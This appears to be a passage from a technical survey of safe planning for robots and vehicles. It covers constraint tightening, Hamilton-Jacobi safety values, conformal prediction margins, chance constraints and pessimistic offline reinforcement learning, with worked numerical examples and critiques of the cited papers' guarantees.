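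Leurent and colleagues prove that if the first search succeeds, later searches do too, the bounds reach the terminal set in finite time, and the system never violates its constraints. The proof assumes that each new prediction lies inside the old one, but the printed formulas do not ensure this. They start each prediction from the latest measurement without intersecting it with the old box, and they centre the predictor on the latest parameter estimate while keeping its half-width fixed. If a friction estimate moves from 1.0 to 1.1 with a half-width of 0.5, the predictor's range moves from 0.5–1.5 to 0.6–1.6 and includes values that the old prediction did not cover. Keeping the old plan as a fallback and intersecting the boxes would fix both problems.

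The test problem is keeping a car in its lane when the friction of the front and rear tyres is unknown. The state is the car's sideways position, heading, sideways speed and rate of turn. The controller is given the position of the lane centre but not the heading and speeds needed to follow it, so it treats these as bounded disturbances. The predictor's conditions were hard to check for this car, so Leurent and colleagues first added a simple feedback that changes the car's natural motion.

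In the simulation, the set of possible friction values shrinks as the car drives. The planner brings the predicted bounds into the terminal set within three seconds, and the car then follows the lane under the feedback law. This single illustrated run shows that the parts of the method work together, but it provides no failure rate or comparison with another controller. The planner also searches by random sampling, which can miss a safe plan that exists, so the theorem alone does not guarantee the car's safety.

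This design suits tasks with a target state to return to. Leurent points out that obstacle avoidance often has no such state, so the thesis uses the tree search for driving among other cars. The tree search could still use a terminal test, for example by accepting only sequences that end in a safe stop.

### Tubes and constraint tightening

Tube MPC replans with the feedback tubes described earlier. If the machine's deviation from its nominal path z always stays in a set E, the planner can shrink the allowed region X by E and check only the nominal path:

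z ∈ X ⊖ E

where X ⊖ E contains the points that stay in X after any deviation in E. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) describes the advantage as robust constraint satisfaction for the cost of optimising one trajectory. The margin also has no effect while the car is far from its limits.

A fixed tube has the same width from the start. *Constraint tightening*, as *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) defines it, begins each prediction at the measured state with a tube of width zero and lets it grow. In the earlier scalar example with feedback, and with a known friction of 0.5, the largest deviation after t seconds is

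s(t) = 0.05(1 − e⁻²ᵗ)

A fixed tube would subtract 0.05 from the limits at every step. Constraint tightening subtracts about 0.009 after a tenth of a second and 0.032 after half a second. Its margin never exceeds 0.05, so the designer can use 0.05 to construct the terminal set.

Unknown parameters complicate both versions because their effect depends on the state and the control. The terminal condition in *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (2022) therefore has to hold for all remaining parameter values and all disturbances. In *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025), new data shrink the parameter set, which also shrinks the tube. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) also recomputes the feedback as data arrive. It proves feasibility with a shifted plan, and its smaller tube lets the controller start from more states.

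The interval controller of Leurent and colleagues handles unknown parameters directly but plans the control as a fixed function of time, so its prediction leaves out the corrections that feedback would make. The predicted boxes may then grow too wide to fit in the terminal set, even if a tube with feedback would fit.

### Safety values

A larger terminal set lets the planner accept more plans. If the only terminal state is a standstill, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has no acceptable one-second plan, because it needs two seconds to stop. The larger set based on stopping distance avoids this problem. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest possible set of this kind.

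It starts from a margin ℓ(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in a collision. The *safety value* of a state is the smallest future margin under the best possible control:

V_s(x) = max over controls of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t))

If there are disturbances, an adversary chooses them to make the margin as small as possible. In the wall example, the best control is full braking, so a car at distance d and speed v has

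V_s = d − v²/10

At 15 metres and full speed, the value is 5, the distance in metres that would remain after an emergency stop. At 5 metres and the same speed, it is −5. A value of zero or more guarantees that the car can avoid a collision forever, and a negative value means that no control can guarantee this.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, prove that the states with V_s ≥ 0 form the largest set in which a controller can keep the system safe. Any state from which some control can keep the system safe forever has V_s ≥ 0, so it already belongs to this set.

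Computing the value exactly requires solving a partial differential equation, usually on a grid. With 100 grid values per variable, the grid needs a million entries for three state variables and a trillion for six. The intersection scene has sixteen state variables, but *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) states that grid methods can handle at most about six.

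Engineers can compute the value for a simplified model, but the result doesn't certify the full system. Didier, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral*, use this value only to guide a random search, then refine the plan with the full model and its constraints. The refinement also fixes a problem with the search, which averages its sampled control sequences. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, all may be safe while their average hits the obstacle. They show that the average solves a least-squares problem, and add the safety constraints to that problem. In their simulations, combining the search and the refinement was safer than using either alone, although the solver can still fail to find a safe plan in time.

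### Learning the safety value

A neural network can approximate the value when a system is too large for a grid, but its errors may make unsafe states look safe. Standard training makes this worse because it teaches the network to satisfy the differential equation, which puts no constraint on the true value at its kinks, for example where swerving left or right is equally good. For systems without disturbances, Jang and Xiao prove that a function that starts from the correct margin and satisfies the equation everywhere except on such a negligible set is never below the true value but may be above it.

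They train a lower bound W instead. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- W never exceeds the current margin ℓ.
- Wherever W is at least zero, some control keeps it from falling as time passes.

If W starts at zero or above, following that control keeps it there. The margin is at least W, so the system never collides. The network's structure enforces the first condition almost exactly. Training enforces the second by searching for violations and penalizing them, and otherwise makes the predicted safe set as large as possible. The network takes only nearby obstacles as input, because distant ones cannot affect the result within the horizon. If there are more than six, some are merged into larger ones, which is also conservative.

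Jang and Xiao tested this on a simple car model with three state variables, for which they could compute the true value. In nine types of scene, over a one-second horizon, the network identified 96.7% to 99.9% of the safe states. It classified no unsafe state as safe, within the accuracy of the grid, and no simulated run from its safe set collided. Each of the six competing methods made at least one of these errors. The new method failed only in three further types of scene, where obstacles were so crowded that the network had to merge them.

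For a quadrotor with ten state variables, they compared the network with DeepReach, an established method that here trained a separate network for each scene. They measured the share of safe states against a reference set found by sampling.

| Scene | Safe states found | Runs with a collision | Runs with a collision, DeepReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 99.5% | 0.004% | 0.10% |
| Many obstacles | 79.3% | 0.16% | 0.29% |
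| Larger room | 96.4% | 0.025% | 13.2% |

The remaining collisions show that the trained network is not a strict lower bound. The method also assumes exact equations of motion without disturbances, so it addresses errors in learning the value, not model error. A value for a one-second horizon certifies safety for only one second, which is not enough for a terminal safe set.

### A learned value as a planning constraint

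Wang and colleagues used a learned safety value as the terminal condition for a robot arm with 14 state variables. The arm had to move a heavy load past an obstacle with limited motor strength. Every plan had to end in a state with a safety value of at least 0.05, a small buffer for errors in the learned value. They prove recursive feasibility using the shifted plan, but only when the value and the model are exact.

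They compared this with ordinary MPC, which has no terminal condition, and with a *safety filter*, which uses the same learned value to correct the ordinary controller's commands. Each method started from 100 random states for each horizon:

| Horizon in seconds | Terminal value constraint | Ordinary MPC | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 80 safe runs | 53 | 80 |
| 0.32 | 81 | 70 | 83 |
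| 0.40 | 84 | 81 | 88 |
| 0.48 | 84 | 83 | 90 |
| 0.60 | 88 | 84 | 82 |

The terminal constraint helped most when the horizon was short. At horizons of 0.4 seconds or more, its small advantage over ordinary MPC could have been due to chance. Over all horizons, 417 of 500 runs were safe with the constraint, compared with 371 for ordinary MPC and 423 for the filter.

In 72 of the planner's 83 failures, its solution stopped satisfying the terminal constraint before the collision, even though the arm was still in the learned safe set. According to the learned value, a safe plan existed, but the solver did not find it. A planner that kept its last accepted plan as a fallback might have avoided some of these collisions. A larger buffer is not a reliable fix, because Wang and colleagues found that it can make the optimisation harder and the solver unstable.

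A real arm carried a load slightly heavier than the one in the model while avoiding a virtual obstacle. The method was safe in eight of ten trials, compared with three for ordinary MPC and four for the filter. Ten trials are too few to measure the difference precisely, and Wang and colleagues state that their learned value provides no formal guarantee.

### Certifying a learned set by sampling

In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) plan for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves and uses known safe regions as refuges. A network learns the set of states from which the robot can reach a refuge within eight seconds without a collision. They test this learned set to obtain a statistical guarantee. The planner keeps the robot in the set so that it can retreat if something goes wrong.

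To certify a predicted set, the program draws N states uniformly from it and simulates the retreat from each one without disturbances. It adds a safety margin for the largest deviation that disturbances could cause, which grows to about 0.55 metres after eight seconds. If k retreats fail, the set passes when

P(Bin(N, ε) ≤ k) ≤ β

where Bin(N, ε) is the number of failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. With confidence 1 − β, the retreat then succeeds from at least a share 1 − ε of the states in the set, whatever the disturbances do within their limits. For ε = 5% and β = one in a million, 270 simulations without a failure are enough.

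The program tests 30 candidate sets of different sizes and uses the largest that passes. It divides β among the candidates to account for this choice. It uses 7,652 simulations, and the largest set can pass even if more than 260 of them fail. If no candidate passes, the robot uses a smaller set, certified in advance for a failure rate of 0.5% over random obstacle maps. This happened for only 6 of 2,367 sets in the planning tests with disturbances.

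In a separate test of the smaller sets on 4,000 maps, two retreats failed to reach the refuge in time and none ended in a collision. The certified sets contained up to 78% of the states that an exact solver found safe, and were about three to eight times faster to compute. When Jang and Xiao retrained the network for their own scenes, it classified unsafe states as safe in two of the nine types of scene. In both types, they had to convert the obstacles into a form the network could accept as input.

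The guarantee applies to a state drawn at random from the set, but a planner does not choose states at random. The 5% of states that may be unsafe could all lie next to obstacles, where the fastest paths run. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes a similar weakness in sampling methods that estimate reachable sets. Even with a limit on the missed volume, these methods can miss a thin or separate part of the set entirely. The problem did not appear in Muenprasitivej and Aksaray's planning tests, where every visited state was safe according to the exact solver.

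A smaller ε would leave less room for such regions, but the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε. *From Global to Local* (2026) gives a general formula for convex problems with d adjustable quantities, in which every sample has to satisfy the constraint:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With d = 1 and β = 10⁻⁶, a risk of 5% requires 593 samples. Cheng, Murray and Burdick consider a risk of 10⁻⁸ necessary for robots among people, which would require about three billion samples.

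## Safety margins from measured prediction errors

A designer who has no equation with parameters to estimate can still run the real system, record the prediction errors, and keep a distance larger than most of them. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses these recorded errors to calculate a margin that covers a new error with a guaranteed probability.

### The quantile rule

Suppose a robot completes nine test runs that played no part in training its model. For each run, the designer notes the largest distance in metres between the predicted and the real position, then sorts the results:

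0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4

Statisticians call these errors *nonconformity scores* and the test runs *calibration* runs. For N calibration runs and a permitted failure probability α, the margin is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For α = 20%, k is 8 and the margin is 0.9 metres. For α = 10%, the margin is 1.4 metres. For α = 5%, k is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the margin is infinite.

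The rule works if a tenth run of the same kind is *exchangeable* with the first nine, meaning that every order of the ten runs is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking any of the ten ranks. With probability 80% it is among the eight smallest, and then it does not exceed the margin of 0.9 metres. The argument doesn't depend on the equations of motion or the shape of the error distribution, so it also holds for a poor model, which gets a larger margin.

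A finite margin requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration runs. For a risk of 10⁻⁸, that is about 100 million runs.

The probability also accounts for chance in the calibration. If the nine test runs happened to be easy, the margin is too small for all later runs. With 100 calibration runs and α = 10%, the margin covers 90.1% of later runs on average, but this share varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. To guard against an unlucky calibration, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. With 1,000 runs, they take the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st, so that the margin covers at least 90% of new runs with 95% confidence.

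### One margin per step or one per run

A plan can fail at any step, so the margins must hold at all steps together. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) predict pedestrians' paths with a neural network and calculate a separate margin for each future step. They then apply the *union bound*: the probability that at least one margin fails is at most the sum of the margins' individual failure probabilities. To keep the total risk to at most 10% over twelve steps, each margin may fail with probability at most 0.83%, which requires at least 119 calibration runs.

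The nine-run example avoids this division because each score is the largest error over a whole run, so nine runs are enough for a total risk of 10%. But the margin is equally large at every step, even though predictions are usually most accurate at the start.

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's plan does not affect how pedestrians move. The guarantee also requires pedestrians to behave as they did during calibration, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that a change in traffic density or visibility can invalidate it.

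### Conformal constraint tightening

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies the quantile rule to a robot's own motion. The robot must reach its goal without a collision with probability at least 1 − α. This is a *chance constraint*, a requirement that may fail with at most a stated probability.

A planning problem M consists of a starting state, a goal region, a set of obstacles and a time limit. Let U(M) be the set of all plans that solve M according to the nominal model. The score of M is the largest error of any of these plans at any step:

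R(M) = max over u in U(M) and over t of ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖

where xₜ is the real state and x̂ₜ the predicted one. The quantile rule turns the scores of the calibration problems into a margin q. As in tube MPC, the planner then shrinks the free space, and here also the goal. It keeps only the states for which the whole ball of radius q around the state lies in the original set.

Any planner can solve this *tightened* problem with the nominal model. Suppose it finds a plan u. The tightened sets lie inside the original ones, so u also solves the original problem in the nominal model and therefore belongs to U(M). With probability at least 1 − α, the score R(M) is at most q, so every real state lies within q of the predicted one. The balls of radius q around the predicted states lie in the free space and the last one lies in the goal, so the real robot avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal.

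The probability applies to a new problem drawn from the same source as the calibration problems. Natraj and colleagues stress that it may not hold for each task. If one problem in ten takes place on ice and the rest on dry ground, a method that always fails on ice can still meet a 90% guarantee.

The tests used random maps, 25 units wide, with five round obstacles. The planner was a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which extends a tree of random motions until a branch reaches the goal. Each system had 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems, and 1 − α ranged from 30% to 90%.

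One system was a car that moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted. The other was a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances and a neural network as its nominal model. In both cases, the actual path stayed within the margin more often than required. At the 90% setting, all of the quadrotor's plans reached the goal safely, compared with about 55% for the same planner without a margin. At the 30% setting, about 80% reached it safely, since a robot that leaves the margin does not necessarily hit anything. With larger margins, the planner found plans for fewer problems.

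### When the planner chooses the plan

Calibration measures the prediction errors for some plans, but the robot executes a plan that the planner selects afterwards. If the selected plans have larger errors than the measured ones, the margin may be too small.

The score R(M) deals with this in theory because it takes the maximum over all plans in U(M). The single event R(M) ≤ q therefore covers whichever plan the planner returns, just as one uncertainty set covers all plans. But nobody can execute every possible plan on a real robot, so Natraj and colleagues approximate the maximum with ten RRT plans per problem, an approximation the proof does not cover.

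Their slow car shows how the approximation could fail. It turns exactly as predicted but covers only part of each step. If it is 20% too slow, its position error is always 20% of the predicted distance from the start. Suppose every goal has a radius of 5 and a centre 20 units away. Every calibration plan drives straight to the near edge of the goal, 15 units away, so all scores are 3 and the margin is 3. This shrinks the goal's radius to 2, and a straight plan must cover 18 units to reach it. The real car stops after 14.4 units, just short of the original goal. The new plan fails even though every calibration error was within the margin, because shrinking the goal made the plan longer and raised its error to 3.6.

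The exact score would prevent this failure because U(M) also contains plans that end at the far edge of the goal, 25 units from the start, where the error is 5. A margin of 5 leaves only the centre of the goal, and the real car then stops at 16 units, inside the goal.

In the experiments, the ten plans were enough to keep the coverage above its target. The experiments used an RRT, which accepts the first plan it finds. They did not test a planner that searches for the highest reward, which selects among plans much more strongly.

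Another kind of selection affects the reported success rates, which count only problems for which the planner found a plan. The theorem does not imply that at least a fraction 1 − α of these plans will succeed, although Natraj and colleagues expect this. If α is 10% and the planner finds plans for 60 of 100 problems, all ten permitted failures could be among those 60, a failure rate of 17%.

#### Limiting the change from a safe policy

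Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that prediction sets lose their guarantee once someone uses them to select a policy, because picking the least cautious policy that still looks safe favours those whose risk has been underestimated. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how far a new one may depart from it. Both policies choose actions at random, and the new one may choose any action at most c times as often as the safe one. If the safe policy breaks a constraint in 0.1% of cases and c is 5, the new policy breaks it in at most 0.5%.

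Prinster and colleagues choose c using the safe policy's data. They start with cautious values and increase c only while the estimated risk stays within the limit. Their guarantee accounts for this choice if the procedure is stable, meaning that replacing one calibration run changes the result only slightly. The guarantee limits only the average loss. The method is less suitable for a search that always returns a single best plan, because the safe policy may almost never choose that plan.

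#### When the plan changes other people's behaviour

Pedestrians react to cars, so a margin measured with one plan may be wrong for the next. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrate after each change of plan and add an allowance for the next change:

new margin = measured margin + L × (largest change in any control command)

The constant L is an upper bound on how strongly the car's commands can affect the pedestrian's path. Because the new plan and the new margin depend on each other, the planner has to find them together. A simpler formula uses a constant κ that combines L with the planner's sensitivity to the margin. If the measured margin q is smaller than the old margin r, the new margin is (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

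In a test with quadrotors, the margin started at 8 metres, the measured value was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, which gives a new margin of 3.82 metres. After five rounds, the margin was about 1 metre. The safety proof allows any κ below 1, but the proof that the margin settles requires κ below 1/3, so that second proof does not cover this experiment.

In a test with a car and a pedestrian, the prediction left out the pedestrian's reaction to the car. The target was for 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay within the margin. With a margin calibrated only once, almost none did. Recalibration without the extra allowance also missed the target in the early rounds, while the full method met it throughout. The simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, so leaving the predicted region did not necessarily mean a collision.

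#### Margins that depend on the state

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) give more weight to calibration errors from states and controls close to the planned ones, so the margin can be small where the model is accurate and large where data are scarce. They add up the risks of the individual steps, so a 1% risk at each of ten steps gives a total of 10%. They then add a term for the difference between the calibration data and the states the robot visits. The planner generally cannot calculate this term because it does not know the true errors in those states.

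Their theorem also assumes that the visited states are independent of the calibration data. But the planner uses the calibrated margins to steer towards states with small predicted errors. Some of these errors may be small only by chance, which is the same selection problem as before.

### Guarding against nearby noise distributions

Selection causes no difficulty if the errors do not depend on the plan. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, use this fact for linear systems with known equations and random disturbances of unknown distribution. A feedback controller keeps the robot near a reference path, and the deviation e from that path obeys

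eₜ₊₁ = (A − BK)eₜ + Dwₜ

where w is the disturbance and K the strength of the feedback. The reference path does not appear in this equation, so deviations measured on one path are valid for every other.

The recorded deviations show only part of the true distribution. Gracia and colleagues therefore consider the set of all distributions within a *Wasserstein distance* ε of the recorded one. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They choose ε large enough that the set contains the true distribution with high confidence.

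The planner finds the worst distribution in the set by moving the nearest recorded points into an obstacle until it has used up ε. For example, suppose one of 100 recorded points lies in an obstacle and the next four are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres away from it. Each point has 1% of the probability, so moving the first of these four uses 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 of ε. If ε is 0.01, moving the first three uses 0.009, and the remaining 0.001 is enough to move a fifth of the fourth point's probability. The worst-case collision probability is therefore 4.2%, compared with 1% in the recorded data.

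A sequence of such sets, one for each time step, forms a tube around the reference path. Gracia and colleagues build the sets from data at 20 selected times and calculate how much the distribution can change between them. With stable feedback, the distribution settles, so one tube can cover an unlimited number of steps with 99.9% confidence. They used 100 million simulated trajectories, far more than a real robot could supply. To need less data, they learn the distribution of only the constrained quantities, such as position.

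The new planner was compared with two older ones that use only the mean and covariance of the disturbances. With Gaussian noise and a passage 0.3 units wide, the new planner found a path in all 100 runs, and the older ones never did. At a width of 0.18, it succeeded in 97 runs but took 84 seconds on average. In open scenes, the older planners worked just as well and ran faster than the full version of the new planner, though a simpler version matched their speed.

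The permitted collision risk in these tests was 1% at each time step. (The paper prints 1% as the required probability of safety, which must be a mistake.) For a plan with 50 steps, the union bound therefore allows a total collision risk of up to 50%, although 99% to 100% of the simulated runs succeeded.

### Intervals for transition probabilities

An earlier method, from *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021), divides the state space into regions and turns the task into a Markov decision process. It counts how many noise samples would take the system from a planned point into each region, and uses the counts to calculate an interval for each transition probability. This gives an *interval Markov decision process*. The intervals form a rectangular uncertainty set, so dynamic programming can find the policy with the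 highest guaranteed probability of success.

The intervals matter most for rare events. If none of 100 samples lands in a region, the simple estimate of its probability is 0, but the 99% interval extends to 9.4%. With 3,200 samples and still no hits, it extends to 0.42%.

Badings and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone in turbulence, with 25,515 regions and a horizon of 64 steps. Policies that used the simple estimates reached the goal much less often than calculated. With intervals, the actual success rate stayed above the calculated minimum, and that minimum passed the required 75% once there were 3,200 samples.

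The theorem gives 99% confidence for each interval separately, but the policy relies on millions of them. The union bound corrects for this by dividing the permitted 1% chance of error among all the intervals. Even for 24 million intervals, this only raises the upper limit in the last example from 0.42% to 0.94%, because the confidence level enters the formula through a logarithm.

### How risk adds up over steps and obstacles

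A car that plans twelve steps ahead among three other vehicles has 36 chances of a collision. If each has a probability of 1%, the union bound gives a total risk of at most 36%. The real total would be about 30% if the events were independent, and 1% if they always happened together. The union bound uses no information about how the events are related, so it must cover the worst case.

Nair, Tseng and Borrelli (2022), in *Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Predictions using Model Predictive Control*, give formulas for the resulting margins. If each constraint may fail with probability p, the margin for Gaussian errors is Φ⁻¹(1 − p) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the planner knows only the mean and the variance, it needs √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations. The following table divides the total risk equally among the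 36 possible collisions:

| Total risk | Gaussian, one constraint | Gaussian, 36 constraints | Mean and variance only, 36 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 60 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 | 6.2 | 60,000 |

If the errors are Gaussian, going from one constraint to 36 adds little to the safety margins, especially when the total risk is low. Without the Gaussian assumption, the margins soon become useless.

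The limits of a worst-case set hold for all steps and vehicles at once, so there is no risk to divide among them. Suppose the error in another vehicle's position changes at every step by a uniformly random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 metres. After twelve steps, the worst-case error is 1.2 metres and the standard deviation is 0.2 metres. For a total risk of 1%, the Gaussian margin is about 0.7 metres, half a metre less than the worst case. For a risk of 10⁻⁸, it is 1.24 metres, more than the worst case. A planner that uses only the mean and variance needs 12 metres even for a risk of 1%. If the limits on the error are reliable, a chance constraint may therefore save no space at very low risk.

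Nair and colleagues compared the three approaches at a simulated intersection with two other vehicles, running each ten times:

| | Worst-case set | Gaussian | Mean and variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that violated a constraint | 1.07% | 3.88% | 3.69% |
| Average closest distance | 0.52 m | 0.19 m | 0.36 m |
| Average time to finish | 9.15 s | 8.59 s | 8.73 s |

The worst-case planner was the safest and took about half a second longer. The other two planners allowed a risk of 2.28% for each constraint separately. By the union bound, their total collision risk over twelve steps and two vehicles is at most 55%.

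Even the worst-case planner violated constraints, although the noise stayed within the assumed limits. To save time, all three planners replaced the exact constraints with linear approximations that are not always conservative. When they found no plan, they braked at full strength, with no guarantee that this would avoid a collision.

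## Penalising uncertain predictions in learned models

A planner that predicts motion with a neural network can also plan cautiously by subtracting a penalty from the reward at every predicted step, or adding one to the predicted safety cost. The penalty grows with the likely error of the prediction. This takes much less computation than finding reachable sets, because the planner only simulates ordinary runs. If the penalty is large enough, the penalised return can still be a lower bound on the true value.

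### How far model error can change a value

For each state and action, the real system and the learned model assign probabilities to the possible next states. The *total-variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If the real chance of a crash is 3% and the model's estimate is 2%, the distance is at least 0.01.

Suppose this distance is at most ε for every state and action, the model uses the correct reward function, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π, and V_m(π) its value in the model. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the gap between them:

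|V(π) − V_m(π)| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce a proof that compares the two values one step at a time. Let g be the largest gap for any starting state. At the first step, the model puts at most ε of the probability on the wrong next states. The values of any two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this mistake changes the discounted value by at most γε/(1 − γ). From the next state on, the gap is again at most g, discounted by γ. Therefore

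g ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γg

and solving for g gives the lemma. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.9, out of a maximum value of 10.

The proof overstates the gap because it lets the model misplace another ε of probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the model and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. This gives the exact worst case:

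1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

| γ | ε | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |

In one example of the worst case, the model predicts that a car will stay at full speed forever, but the car actually has a 1% chance of crashing at every step and earns nothing after a crash. The car's predicted value is 10 and its true value is 9.17. The difference is small, even though the car crashes within twelve steps 11% of the time.

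### Turning the limit into a penalty

Subtracting the same 0.9 from every policy's value would not change how the policies rank, so the penalty has to be larger where the predictions are less reliable.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive such a penalty from an exact formula for the gap:

V_m(π) − V(π) = γE_m[G₀ + γG₁ + γ²G₂ + …]

Here E_m is an average over runs in the learned model. Gₙ compares two averages of the true value of the next state, one using the model's probabilities and the other using the real ones. The planner can't compute Gₙ because it doesn't know the true values. But if u(x, a) is an upper limit on the total-variation distance for state x and action a, the size of Gₙ is at most u(xₙ, aₙ)/(1 − γ). With λ = γ/(1 − γ), this gives

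V(π) ≥ E_m[Σ γⁿ(R(xₙ) − λu(xₙ, aₙ))]

The right-hand side is the *penalised value*. The planner can compute it using only the model, and it never exceeds the true value as long as u is a valid limit everywhere. The inequality then holds for all policies at once, including the one the search selects.

For γ = 0.9, λ is 9. The penalty is 0.009 for an action whose prediction may be off by 0.001, and 0.9 for one whose prediction may be off by 0.1, which is almost the whole reward for driving at full speed. If u is 0.01 everywhere, the penalties add up to 0.9, the same as in the simulation lemma.

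Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the highest penalised value earns at least

V(π) − 2λE_m[Σ γⁿu(xₙ, aₙ)]

for every other policy π. The factor of 2 appears because the model may underrate π by as much as the total penalty, and the planner then subtracts that penalty as well. If π is the policy that collected the training data, the model should be fairly accurate along its path and the penalty small. The new policy should then be at least nearly as good as the old one.

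### Penalties on reward

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation) learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings, and cannot try anything out. Yu and colleagues train several neural networks on the recordings. Each network predicts an average next state and a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and treat λ as a setting to tune.

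MOPO scored higher than a similar method without the penalty on 11 of 12 sets of recordings from simulated walking and running robots. The exception was a one-legged hopping robot, with recordings from an expert policy and a partly trained one. On a scale where the expert scores 100, MOPO scored 24, the method without the penalty 56, and simple imitation of the recorded actions 112. The performance guarantee allows such a result only if the penalties along the imitated path are large. Otherwise, either the penalty was not a valid limit on the model's error or training failed to find the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) states more generally that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings include an expert.

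*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard threshold instead. A state-action pair counts as known if the designer can guarantee that the total-variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions is at most α. Every unknown pair sends the simulated machine to a permanent halt state with the lowest possible reward. If a plan crosses a short uncertain stretch, MOPO penalises only those steps, while MOReL removes all later reward.

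The value in this pessimistic model is only approximately a lower bound on the true value, because predictions in the known region can be off by α. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the planner knows the starting state, the model's value can exceed the true value by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, this is 1.8, where values can range from −10 to 10. Subtracting 1.8 from the model's value would give a guaranteed lower bound.

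In practice, Kidambi and colleagues can't measure the distance to the real system, so they train four networks and treat a combination of state and action as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. In their tests, the pessimistic value never substantially exceeded the real one. They also prove that no offline method can avoid a loss in the worst case if the recordings leave out situations that the best policy needs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends simulated runs in a halt state, but with a reward of 0 from then on instead of a large negative one.

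### Conservative values without a model

Some methods learn values directly from recordings, without predicting the next state. They estimate Q(x, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state x and then following the policy. Training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates, including some that are missing from the recordings and whose estimates are too high.

*Conservative Q-learning*, by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a term to the training objective:

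α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

Training minimises this term together with the usual prediction error, so it lowers the estimates for actions that the policy prefers but the recordings rarely contain.

With only the first average in the brackets, Kumar and colleagues prove that every estimate is a lower bound if α is large enough. The full version is less pessimistic, but it only guarantees that the average over the policy's actions does not exceed the policy's true value. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions, both truly worth 5, and the estimates are 7 and 1. Their average of 4 is a valid lower bound, but a planner that picks the action with the higher estimate gets one estimated at 7 that is worth only 5. A planner therefore can't treat individual estimates from this version as lower bounds.

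The required α depends on the amount of data for each state and on constants the designer doesn't know. Kumar and colleagues tune it automatically for continuous actions and fix it by hand for discrete ones. On all three tasks where they compared predicted and real returns, the predicted average was below the real one.

### Penalties on safety costs

A designer can keep safety separate from reward by giving unsafe events a cost and limiting the expected total cost to C. If the planner adds a valid penalty to the cost at every step, the penalised total is never below the true expected cost, so any policy that keeps the penalised total within C also meets the limit in reality. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound for its method, CAP.

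For problems with finitely many states, they give a penalty that is valid with probability 1 − δ:

u = √((S/8n) ln(4SA/δ))

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and n how often the data contain that action in that state. The method trains a new model after each round of data collection, so they divide δ among the rounds to cover every policy used during training.

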